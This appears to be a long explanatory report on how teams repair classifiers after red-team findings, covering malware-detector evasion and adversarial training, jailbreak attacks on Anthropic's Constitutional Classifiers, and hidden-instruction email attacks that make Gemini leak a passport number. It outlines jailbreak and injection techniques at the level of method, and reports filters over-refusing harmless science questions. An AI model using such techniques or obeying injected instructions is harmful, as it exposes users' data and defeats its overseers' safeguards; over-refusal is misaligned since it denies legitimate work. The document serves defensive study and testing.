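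SafeMind tests the defences of a whole network, so its results can't show how well a malware classifier resists altered files. The published figures cover only the defending model, and none compares the system with a human red team. NVIDIA says that in CrowdStrike's internal evaluations, that model was 13% more accurate than the leading proprietary model tested and cost 97% less, while eSecurity Planet puts the saving at 99%.

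## Does a fix hold against the next attack?

A fix usually stops the attack that prompted it. Whether it also stops the next one depends mainly on how different the two attacks are. A fix that works well against familiar changes can fail almost completely against new ones.

### Why repairing a model differs from repairing code

All of a classifier's parameters together produce every score, so engineers can't fix a flaw by correcting a faulty line of code. When they retrain a phishing filter on 20 altered pages, the scores of unrelated pages change too.

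In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe lessons from examining deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They had full access to these systems and found that even basic security practices such as patching were difficult to apply. A team can often retrain a model to handle a new kind of malicious input, but in what Evtimov and colleagues call "whack-a-mole", attackers then adapt and the team has to start again.

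Retraining can also cause more false alarms. If a detector scans a million harmless files a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 1,000 false alarms daily. If the retrained detector also catches 50 more malicious files a day, customers get 20 extra false alarms for each additional malicious file caught.

Raising the threshold would bring the rate back down, but it could also cancel out much of the benefit of the repair.

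### The choice of repairs

Retraining is only one of the options, and each has its own costs:

| Repair | What the team does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on findings | Adds evasive inputs with their correct labels to the training data | Changes other verdicts; needs many samples and a lot of computing |
| Dropping or constraining features | Removes features that attackers can easily manipulate, or limits their influence | Loses useful information about ordinary files |
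| Combining models | Bases the verdict on several different classifiers | Takes more work to run and maintain; the code that combines them may have flaws |
| Adding a rule or another layer | Checks for the trick separately from the classifier | May stop only that trick; can slow down scanning or add false alarms |

Limiting what a classifier can use sometimes makes it much worse at detecting ordinary malware. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) tested a defence that hides a random 25% of a program's executable bytes before classification. One attack's success rate fell from 86% to 65%. But the detection rate on ordinary malware, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 96% to 56%, a loss few vendors would accept to block about a quarter of the attacks that had worked.

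Rules can work when the team knows exactly what the attacker changes. For example, if an attack swaps instructions for equivalent ones, the product can rewrite every program into a standard form before classifying it. Earlier research found that this worked, but Lucas and colleagues doubt that it is practical, because the product would have to take apart and rewrite every program it scans.

### The Cylance repair

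The security company Cylance combined several of these repairs in 2019. On 18 July, researchers at Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, CylancePROTECT. They had found that the product's classifier relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased towards a particular game. They could add selected strings to a malicious file to change the file's score enough to avoid detection.

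Their summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports that this worked on all ten of the top malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice, puts the success rate at about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Either rate would have been serious, because the attack took little skill and didn't require rewriting the malware. The notice has no CVE number and its severity fields are blank, which illustrates how poorly the usual scoring system fits these flaws.

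#### What the vendor changed

BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, at first confirmed that attackers could use the flaw to bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". In an update on 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) described the problem more narrowly, as a bypass of one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and denied that it was universal. The product's other defences, such as script control and memory protection, might have stopped some of the altered files when they ran, but the company didn't say how many.

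In its fuller statement, BlackBerry (2019) listed three changes:

- It added controls to the parser, the code that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features had too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The company had already fixed the version that scored files on its servers and planned to update customers' computers within days. It did not report whether the changes raised the false-positive rate or weakened detection of ordinary malware.

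#### Did it hold?

BlackBerry later asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to check the repair. SE Labs altered several types of common malware, using the original technique and others that attackers might find attractive. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the new version detected every variation.

This is better evidence than a test of the original trick alone, but BlackBerry doesn't give the number of variations or describe the additional techniques. The number matters because a detector that still missed one variation in 20 would have about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of catching all 30 in a test of 30 independent variations.

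The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough freedom to tamper with files. It based this on successful attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether file structure made such attacks harder. The SE Labs result doesn't settle the disagreement, since an attacker who studied the repaired model might find a technique that SE Labs hadn't tried.

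#### What a test before release would have needed

Adding harmless content to malware is one of the simplest tricks testers use, so a red team could have found this flaw without a sophisticated algorithm, but it would have had to choose the right content. The product combined several models and had a way of recognising trusted software. A good test would have taken content from software the product trusted, added it to malware from many families, confirmed that the files still worked, and scanned them again.

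The team could also have measured how much each group of features could lower the score on its own. If text strings alone could turn a confident "malicious" verdict into "harmless", the team would have had a warning before it found the most reliable strings. It should then have run the altered files with the product's other defences switched on, to learn how serious the flaw was for customers.

The CERT Coordination Center advises developers to test their products with public toolkits that generate adversarial examples. But many of the attacks in these toolkits change numerical inputs, so testers would still need to produce working files.

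### Does it help to combine several models?

Using several different models should make an attacker's job harder, because the attacker has to fool them all at once. Microsoft used this approach in its antivirus product, Windows Defender, as Parikh, Stewart and Treit explained in their 2018 Black Hat conference talk, *Protecting the Protector*.

Some of Defender's models run on the customer's computer, so they work without an internet connection. Others run on Microsoft's servers, where attackers can't test files in private.

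Microsoft gave its server classifiers different features, training algorithms, training data and settings. For example, one examines a file's properties, another its behaviour, and others its fuzzy hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when a file changes slightly. Another model, the stacked ensemble, combines their results into an overall verdict. In one of the talk's examples, three classifiers gave a file a malware probability below 0.1 and a fourth gave it 0.99. One of the ensembles combined the evidence into a score of 0.91 and classified the file as malware.

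#### How Microsoft tested the ensemble

Parikh and colleagues simulated an attack that compromised one classifier, and reported that the ensemble was robust to it at a false-positive rate of 1%. In another test, they added classifiers that gave random answers. With ten of these, the detection rate fell from 96.18% to 95.85% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8746% to 0.9131%. They call the effect negligible, but on a million harmless files a day, it would add 385 false alarms to the existing 8,746.

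Random answers are also easier to handle than the same mistake from several classifiers. An attacker can cause such a shared mistake with one trick if the classifiers rely on similar information. In the 2021 phishing contest, for instance, three of the seven models often gave identical scores. A vendor should therefore test both what happens when one model fails and whether one altered file can fool several models.

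Parikh and colleagues also found that some input features in their own evaluation gave away the correct label, which made the ensemble look better than it was. When the team removed the features it knew about, the detection rate on an hour of live data fell from 92.2% to 82.0%. A product team that tests a repair with leaked labels could conclude that a useless repair had worked.

#### Flaws between the models

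In the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined, the vulnerability often came from the code that combined the results of several models. If one model fails to reject an invalid input, for example, a later model may have to process something unlike anything in its training data. Making each model more accurate won't necessarily fix this, so the red team has to test the complete product.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system. Defenders can therefore set a product to stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This doesn't repair the classifier, but it makes each evasion harder. It works best when the product runs on the company's own servers, since an attacker may be able to reset a private copy.

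### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, the most successful of the four repairs in the McAfee study, engineers try to make the classifier perform well even on the most damaging version of each input. With slightly simplified notation, McFadden and colleagues express the goal as:

min over φ of E[ max over *x*′ ∈ Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; φ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training sample and *y* is its correct label. The function *f* is the classifier, and φ stands for its parameters. The loss, *L*, increases as the classifier's answer gets worse. Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* the attacker is allowed to make, and E is the average over the training data.

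The inner part finds the altered version of each sample that gives the classifier the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of those losses.

Suppose a malicious file has three altered versions, to which the detector assigns malware probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. With the common loss −ln(*p*), where *p* is that probability, the losses are about 0.11, 0.36 and 2.30. The inner part selects the third version, which has the largest loss, and training changes the parameters to reduce that loss. But if an attacker can make a fourth version that the team left out of Δ(*x*), the formula does not include it, even if the detector gives it a probability of only 0.01.

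A real file has too many possible versions to check them all, so engineers use an attacking program to find versions the classifier gets wrong, retrain the classifier on them, attack the new classifier and repeat. The final classifier can only be as good as the attacking program and the list of changes that program can make.

### Hardening a detector that reads raw bytes

Lucas and colleagues applied adversarial training to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly. They defended it against three attacks: moving pieces of code within the file, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and adding bytes that never run. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. After each repair, the researchers attacked the retrained model, the important step missing from the McAfee study.

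| Attack | Success before training | After training on that attack | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Adding bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

Training on all three attacks gave more balanced protection, but the detection rate on ordinary malware fell from 96.1% to 91.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the detector missed more than twice as much ordinary malware as before. The researchers could see this drop clearly because they held the false-positive rate constant.

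The training also helped against some changes it hadn't included, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. Lucas and colleagues found that the repaired detector caught 49% of files altered in these ways, compared with 23% for the original.

#### What kind of training samples worked?

Training the detector on randomly moved code reduced that attack's success from 90% to 78%, while training it on moves chosen to fool it reduced success to 13%. So a program that uses the detector's answers to choose its changes may be a better source of training samples than one that applies a fixed list at random, even if both can produce working files.

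Training on more extreme samples didn't always help. Training on attacks that added large amounts of data lowered the detection rate from 96% to 17%, and the attacks succeeded more often than before. Training on smaller additions also gave some protection against larger ones.

#### The computing cost

Generating enough full-strength examples of one attack would have taken about 31 years if a computer made them one at a time. The team used weaker versions, made the software faster, and divided the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers. Training then took between one and ten days. Training on the weaker versions still gave good protection against full-strength attacks, so a vendor may not need to use the most computation for every training sample.

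Lucas and colleagues also tried altering bytes without keeping the programs working. This took less computation and reduced the success of all three attacks, but the detection rate fell to 86%. A later paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, also describes this shortcut as far less effective.

### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus product

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports a more successful repair to a component of a widely used commercial antivirus product. The component classified programs from reports of their behaviour, including the files they opened and the system functions they called. The researchers used reinforcement learning to alter these reports to evade detection, making only changes they believed a working program could produce. They retrained the model on the evasive reports and repeated the process 15 times.

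Before the repair, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of malicious reports when it could make up to 1,000 changes, and on 80.2% when it could make up to 2,000. These limits were generous, since the average report had about 1,000 entries. After the repair, a new attacking program succeeded 0% of the time with the lower limit and 1.6% with the higher one. Training on changes calculated from gradients barely helped, leaving the success rate at about 72%. Many of those changes didn't correspond to anything a real program could do.

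Accuracy on unaltered programs rose slightly, from 99.0% to 99.1%, but the paper doesn't give the false-positive rate. About a third of the programs were clean. If the test set had the same mix, a model with 99.1% accuracy could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to 2.7% of the clean files. The claim that this repair had almost no drawbacks is therefore less well supported than Lucas and colleagues' finding that theirs had one. The malware also came from only three families, which may have made ordinary classification easier.

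#### What the guarantee covers

The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee, in which an attacker earns a reward of 1 for each successful evasion and 0 for each failure. If the best possible attacker earns an average of 1 − *p*, the model resists attack with probability *p*. For example, if that attacker succeeds 2% of the time, the model resists 98% of the time.

Applying this result requires knowing how well the best possible attacker would do. A trained attack program gives only an estimate, because a better one might find evasions it missed. The guarantee also covers only the changes the researchers let the attacker make. These included additions and some replacements, but not rewriting a program's source code, which a malware author could do. The researchers also warn that adversarial training can make a model weaker against attacks left out of training.

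The attacking program changed the reports directly, which took about 45 hours, instead of creating and running every altered file, which would have taken about seven years. The researchers checked examples to make sure that real programs could produce such changes, but the 0% result still comes from altered reports.

### REPLICANT and a more realistic attacker

REPLICANT, published by McFadden and colleagues in August 2026, is a program that attacks Android malware detectors. It sees only whether the target detector labels an app harmless or malicious, with no score. It first learns to attack a substitute detector trained on different data, then applies what it has learned to the real target.

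At each step, REPLICANT either submits the app or changes it again by adding a piece of code taken from a harmless app. It can submit each malicious app up to 20 times. The researchers tested seven detectors with three sets of features, including cases where the substitute and target had different designs or features.

REPLICANT succeeded against 78.8% of the malicious apps on average, using 7.4 queries per app. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the success rate was 96.6%. Pierazzi and colleagues' earlier attack, with the same changes available, reached 65.2% across all settings, and choosing changes at random reached 59.4%. Learning gave REPLICANT a much larger advantage than it gave the Endgame agent, but a random attacker with a good list of changes was still a serious threat.

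Adapting to the target mattered even more. When the researchers used the substitute detector to create evasive apps and then sent the finished apps to the target, only 43.3% evaded it. A red team that tests a product only with samples made to evade another detector could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

These percentages hold only if the altered apps work. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change the features and ran the attacks using those values. Scano and colleagues found serious problems when they built and ran apps altered by an earlier program of this type, so the success rate might be lower if the apps were fully tested on a phone.

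#### How much protection did training add?

The researchers then ran 15 rounds of adversarial training using a version of REPLICANT with full access to the detector. In each round, they trained a new attacker, collected the evasive samples it found, and retrained the detector. Afterwards, full-access REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. A full-access version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which the detectors hadn't trained on, succeeded 16.3% of the time.

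This is the basis for the claim that hardening reduces attack success to below 17%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 78.8%, because that attacker saw only verdicts and the average covered three sets of features instead of one. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack was a large exception to the average, still succeeding against one hardened detector 51.2% of the time.

Training on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack instead gave much weaker protection. REPLICANT then succeeded 62.4% of the time, and the attack used in training succeeded 35.6% of the time. McFadden and colleagues think their method worked better because it collected samples throughout the attacker's training, which covered many routes to evasion. The older method repeatedly chose the change that looked best at the time, so it explored fewer possibilities.

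The stronger protection lowered the detectors' average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

#### When attackers gain new changes

The researchers next trained the detectors using only half of the available changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave the attacker more changes, 10% of the full list at a time, without retraining the detectors. With the full list, the attacker succeeded 91.3% of the time.

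This result is the strongest reason not to treat adversarial training as a permanent fix. The attacker needed only changes that the team had left out of training, not a new type of program or more information about the detector. A product team can check for the same problem by withholding some kinds of changes during a repair and using them in the final test.

### Keeping a repaired detector up to date

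A vendor would have to update its detector even if attackers' methods stayed the same, because ordinary apps and malware change over time. McFadden and colleagues compared ways of maintaining detectors over three years. For ordinary updates, they used active learning. Each month, they selected 400 apps that the detector was unsure about, added them to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained the detector.

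| Method | Average F1 score over time | Success of full-access attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training before release | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Updates that include new evasive samples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Adversarial training before release blocked almost all of these attacks, but the detector became poor at classifying new apps. Ordinary updates restored most of its accuracy but raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. The updates included none of REPLICANT's evasive versions and didn't train the detector against the version of each app most likely to evade it. The detector probably lost some of what it had learned about evasive apps as its parameters changed to fit the new ones.

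The researchers' solution, Robust AL, runs one round of REPLICANT on the newly collected malware at each monthly update and adds the successful evasions to the training data along with the ordinary apps. The method nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary updates and kept the attack success rate at 0.6%.

However, the researchers trained the attackers in this comparison once and used them for all three years, so the attackers didn't learn from the updated detectors. The 0.6% therefore shows that the updates preserved protection against an old attacker, much as a regression test would. In the earlier experiment, an attacker with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

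A vendor that uses Robust AL should also train a new attacker against each updated detector before release. When the red team finds a new kind of change, the vendor should add it to the attacker's list, because retraining with the old list would leave the detector unprepared for it.

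## What happened when the loop was run on the filters around language models?

Chatbot developers train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get past this training. Some developers therefore add classifiers around the model. One classifier scores the user's prompt, another scores the model's answer, and the product blocks the exchange if either score is too high. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published results from several rounds of attacking and repairing such a system.

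Like malware detectors, these filters have to balance missed attacks against false alarms, which here leave someone's harmless question unanswered. But text is much easier to change than a program. An attacker can rephrase, translate or encode a request without worrying that it will crash, and can spread it over a long conversation in which no single message looks dangerous.

### Judging an answer

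A tester can run altered malware in a sandbox to see whether it still works, but after a jailbreak somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it would help a criminal. Researchers don't agree on how to do that. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six approaches in 76 red-teaming studies, including borrowed definitions, harm ratings and language models that act as judges. Only three of the studies used human annotators. One simple test counts an attack as a failure if the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, so nonsense without such a phrase would count as a success.

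*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's stricter method. The researchers put each forbidden question to a model without safeguards and used its answers to generate a rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer would contain. A language model then used this list to mark the answers that testers obtained. If the unguarded answers covered 12 points on average, an answer that covered six would count as a success.

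### The prototype and its red team

The system takes its name from its "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow the model to explain school chemistry but not to help anyone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for every category, and the team makes more by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, the team can rewrite the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real attacks.

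Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier has to check it before it is complete. The classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the product cuts the answer off as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that reliably get highly detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who can't check the answers needs help with nearly all of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues offer a similar model only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In practice, a jailbreak that works on one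 question is more likely to work on the next.

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme let them resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The team estimates from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the work (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

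None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the team required full detail, no report passed on more than five. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, because only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while over 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

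Many of the best reports were weaker than they looked because they exploited flaws in the grader more than in the filter. The testers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to give very long answers that scored points because of their length.

The count also leaves out one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of the classifier, but an attacker could exploit a flaw in any part of the product.

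The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial product. The high refusal rate also makes the red-team result less impressive, because a filter that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests will block many attacks without detecting them.

### Making the filter usable

The team then rebuilt the filters to refuse less often. It greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, made the training examples more varied and switched to a smaller, cheaper model. Claude blocked 14% of computer-generated jailbreaks without the filters and over 95% with them, in a test that included some kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

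The new filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant. Running the model with them took 23.7% more compute.

However, this version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same methods to the prototype's wider range of topics, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point increase therefore doesn't reflect the effect of filtering all the topics that the 183 testers had attacked. The filters also wrongly blocked harmless chemistry questions more often than the average. And the 95% came from an automated test, which didn't measure how the new filters would perform against people trying to get past them.

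### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons, apparently built with the revised method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people got past at least one of the eight questions. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

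Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because that participant had to feed the model parts of an answer. The successful methods included disguising the answer, setting up fictional roles and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

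Blocking 95% of generated attacks had therefore not ruled out a single method that worked on every question.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filters and fixed any weakness they had found.

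The grader, a language model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that grading them again would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. A red team that uses a language model as a judge should count refusals separately, or it may record successful attacks as failures.

#### Patching a flaw or redesigning the filter

Anthropic also gave early versions of the filters to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their testers had much better access than the public. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unprotected models for comparison, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. They found flaws before and after release.

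Anthropic patched one of these flaws, in which a false note in the text could get a request past the classifier. To exploit another, the testers encoded a whole harmful exchange so that the usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic decided that patching that one jailbreak would leave the underlying problem in place, so it restructured the system.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next version in January 2026, starting from two weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The old output classifier never saw the prompt, so it was unlikely to recognise some of these answers.

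Such tricks can make the model's answers less useful to the attacker, just as changing a malicious program can break it. The researchers applied two of them to a set of difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one trick and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

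#### Reading both sides

The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Running the filters then took about 50% more compute. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front, which checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are tolerable because it only flags exchanges for a second check and never blocks them itself.

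The last change replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model computes anyway as it writes. If ψ is the list of those internal numbers at one token, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is:

*p* = σ(*w* · ψ + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

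Training the probe was awkward because each label covered a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with perfectly ordinary remarks, and a probe that learned to flag those would also flag harmless conversations that began the same way. The team therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and gave each position *t* a weight in the training loss according to its averaged score *z*:

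weight at *t* = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

With τ set to 1, as in the study, scores of −2, 0 and 3 would get weights of about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for treating an ordinary opening as harmless. But if the score jumps during a harmless conversation, the position where it jumps gets most of the weight and the penalty is large.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, a property Microsoft also wanted in its antivirus ensemble.

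#### What the testers found

Anthropic ran a paid red-teaming programme on each stage of the design. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. By a similar standard, some of the nine best reports against the 2025 prototype might also have counted.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost of filters |
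|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found only one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the older design in the first row had gotten answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours each.

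The saving in cost is very large, and no plausible measurement error would remove it. The evidence for greater robustness is thinner, because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. (This treats the findings as independent, which they may not be.)

The tests also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers more guidance and raised the top reward to $35,000. The extra guidance and higher rewards should have made those systems look weaker, which strengthens the researchers' conclusion, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones.

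The result also depends on who does the testing. The rewards programme found no universal jailbreaks in the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A product team that relied on the programme alone would have greatly overestimated the system's security.

#### Three practical lessons

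Cunningham and colleagues also learned from running the programme that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, as happened with the 128 extra tokens a year earlier. A team therefore has to test the complete product. Evtimov and colleagues had found much the same in systems that combine several models.

Anthropic also wants regular human red teaming alongside automatically generated tests. The tests are quick enough to guide daily work, but a team that keeps improving its scores on them may overfit to a limited set of attacks.

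The third lesson is to give testers sample questions and the rubrics for marking them. Testers then understand what counts as a serious finding, and the company spends less time on reports that don't qualify. One risk is that testers who know the marking scheme can write for the grader, as the first group did. Anthropic reduced this risk by sharing old questions and rubrics and keeping the new ones for the actual test.

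### Later attacks on the same filters

In February 2026, UK AISI announced that an automated attack on the best-defended systems had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5. The jailbreaks also worked on harmful biology questions that the attacking program had not used to develop them. This result is consistent with the footnote about expert testers. A filter can hold up for hundreds of hours against people working for a reward and still fail against specialists with good software.

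The filters still have some use. Computer Weekly reports that the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and, several generations of models later, several hours, though all the systems they tested were still vulnerable. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to repair the flaw and reports back.

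A few hours is a short time for a skilled, motivated team. It may be long enough to deter a casual user, and it gives the company more chances to notice an account whose requests keep triggering the filters.

### The price in refused requests

Refusals are easy to undercount or compare unfairly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals in the 2025 paper, which the earlier team measured on different traffic with a different set of rules. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about 32%. Two of the final system's predecessors refused even less.

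An average over all traffic also hides which users the filter affects most. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or computer intrusions, so even a very clumsy filter would hardly affect them, but it may block a chemist or a security engineer every day. A product team should therefore measure refusals separately for the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how serious that drawback can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests that triggered the model's safeguards. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Such questions are much closer to the forbidden topics than ordinary conversation is, so the drop doesn't measure how often most users were affected, but it matters a great deal to scientists.

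Anthropic has tried to make false alarms less disruptive as well as rarer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the product passes it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. The user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. In a test of longer tasks in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to an older model. Some of that difference may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

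Repairs can still push the refusal rate back up. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Anthropic says on its support pages that it is working to make the safeguards more precise.

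### Gemini and instructions hidden in email

Google's Gemini can read a user's email and act on it, so someone other than the user can try to attack it by hiding instructions in a message. Microsoft's RAMPART tests for the same kind of attack. The main defence that Shi, Lin and colleagues describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is further training of the model itself, though they also tried separate classifiers.

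In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The earlier conversation contains a passport number, and the email contains text designed to make Gemini send that number to the attacker. A program checks whether Gemini tried to send the passport number to the attacker's address, so the team needs no rubric.

The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the same hidden text has to work on many users. Shi and colleagues write the attacker's goal roughly as:

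*x*\* = arg max over *x* of E[ *A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*) ]

*x* is the hidden text, *u* the user's request and *d* the private data. *M* is Gemini's response, and *A* is 1 if that response reveals the data and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over many users. The best text, *x*\*, is the one that succeeds most often. The team developed each text on one set of invented conversations and tested it on 500 others.

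Google's staff found their first successful attacks by hand, then automated the search because manual testing could not keep up with new versions. They used three main programs. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes the hidden text and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random text and keeps whatever makes Gemini more likely to obey. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several variants at once and drops the worst, using only Gemini's responses. In every setting, at least one program found a text that worked in over 70% of test conversations against an undefended Gemini 2.0, for less than $10.

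#### Defences that an attacker can adapt to

Shi and colleagues next added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. They first tried hidden texts developed against the undefended model, then ran the three attack programs directly against each defended version. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and program, this adaptive attack did at least as well as the earlier texts.

It did worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the attacking program confusing feedback without removing the weakness, since the old texts still worked. A tester who ran only adaptive attacks would have overestimated those defences, so a red team needs to run both adaptive attacks and the old texts.

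#### Before and after further training

For Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the hidden instructions, and added these pairs to the model's training. The email tool appeared in this training, but the calendar tool did not. The table shows how often the best text from each program obtained a passport number:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
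|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
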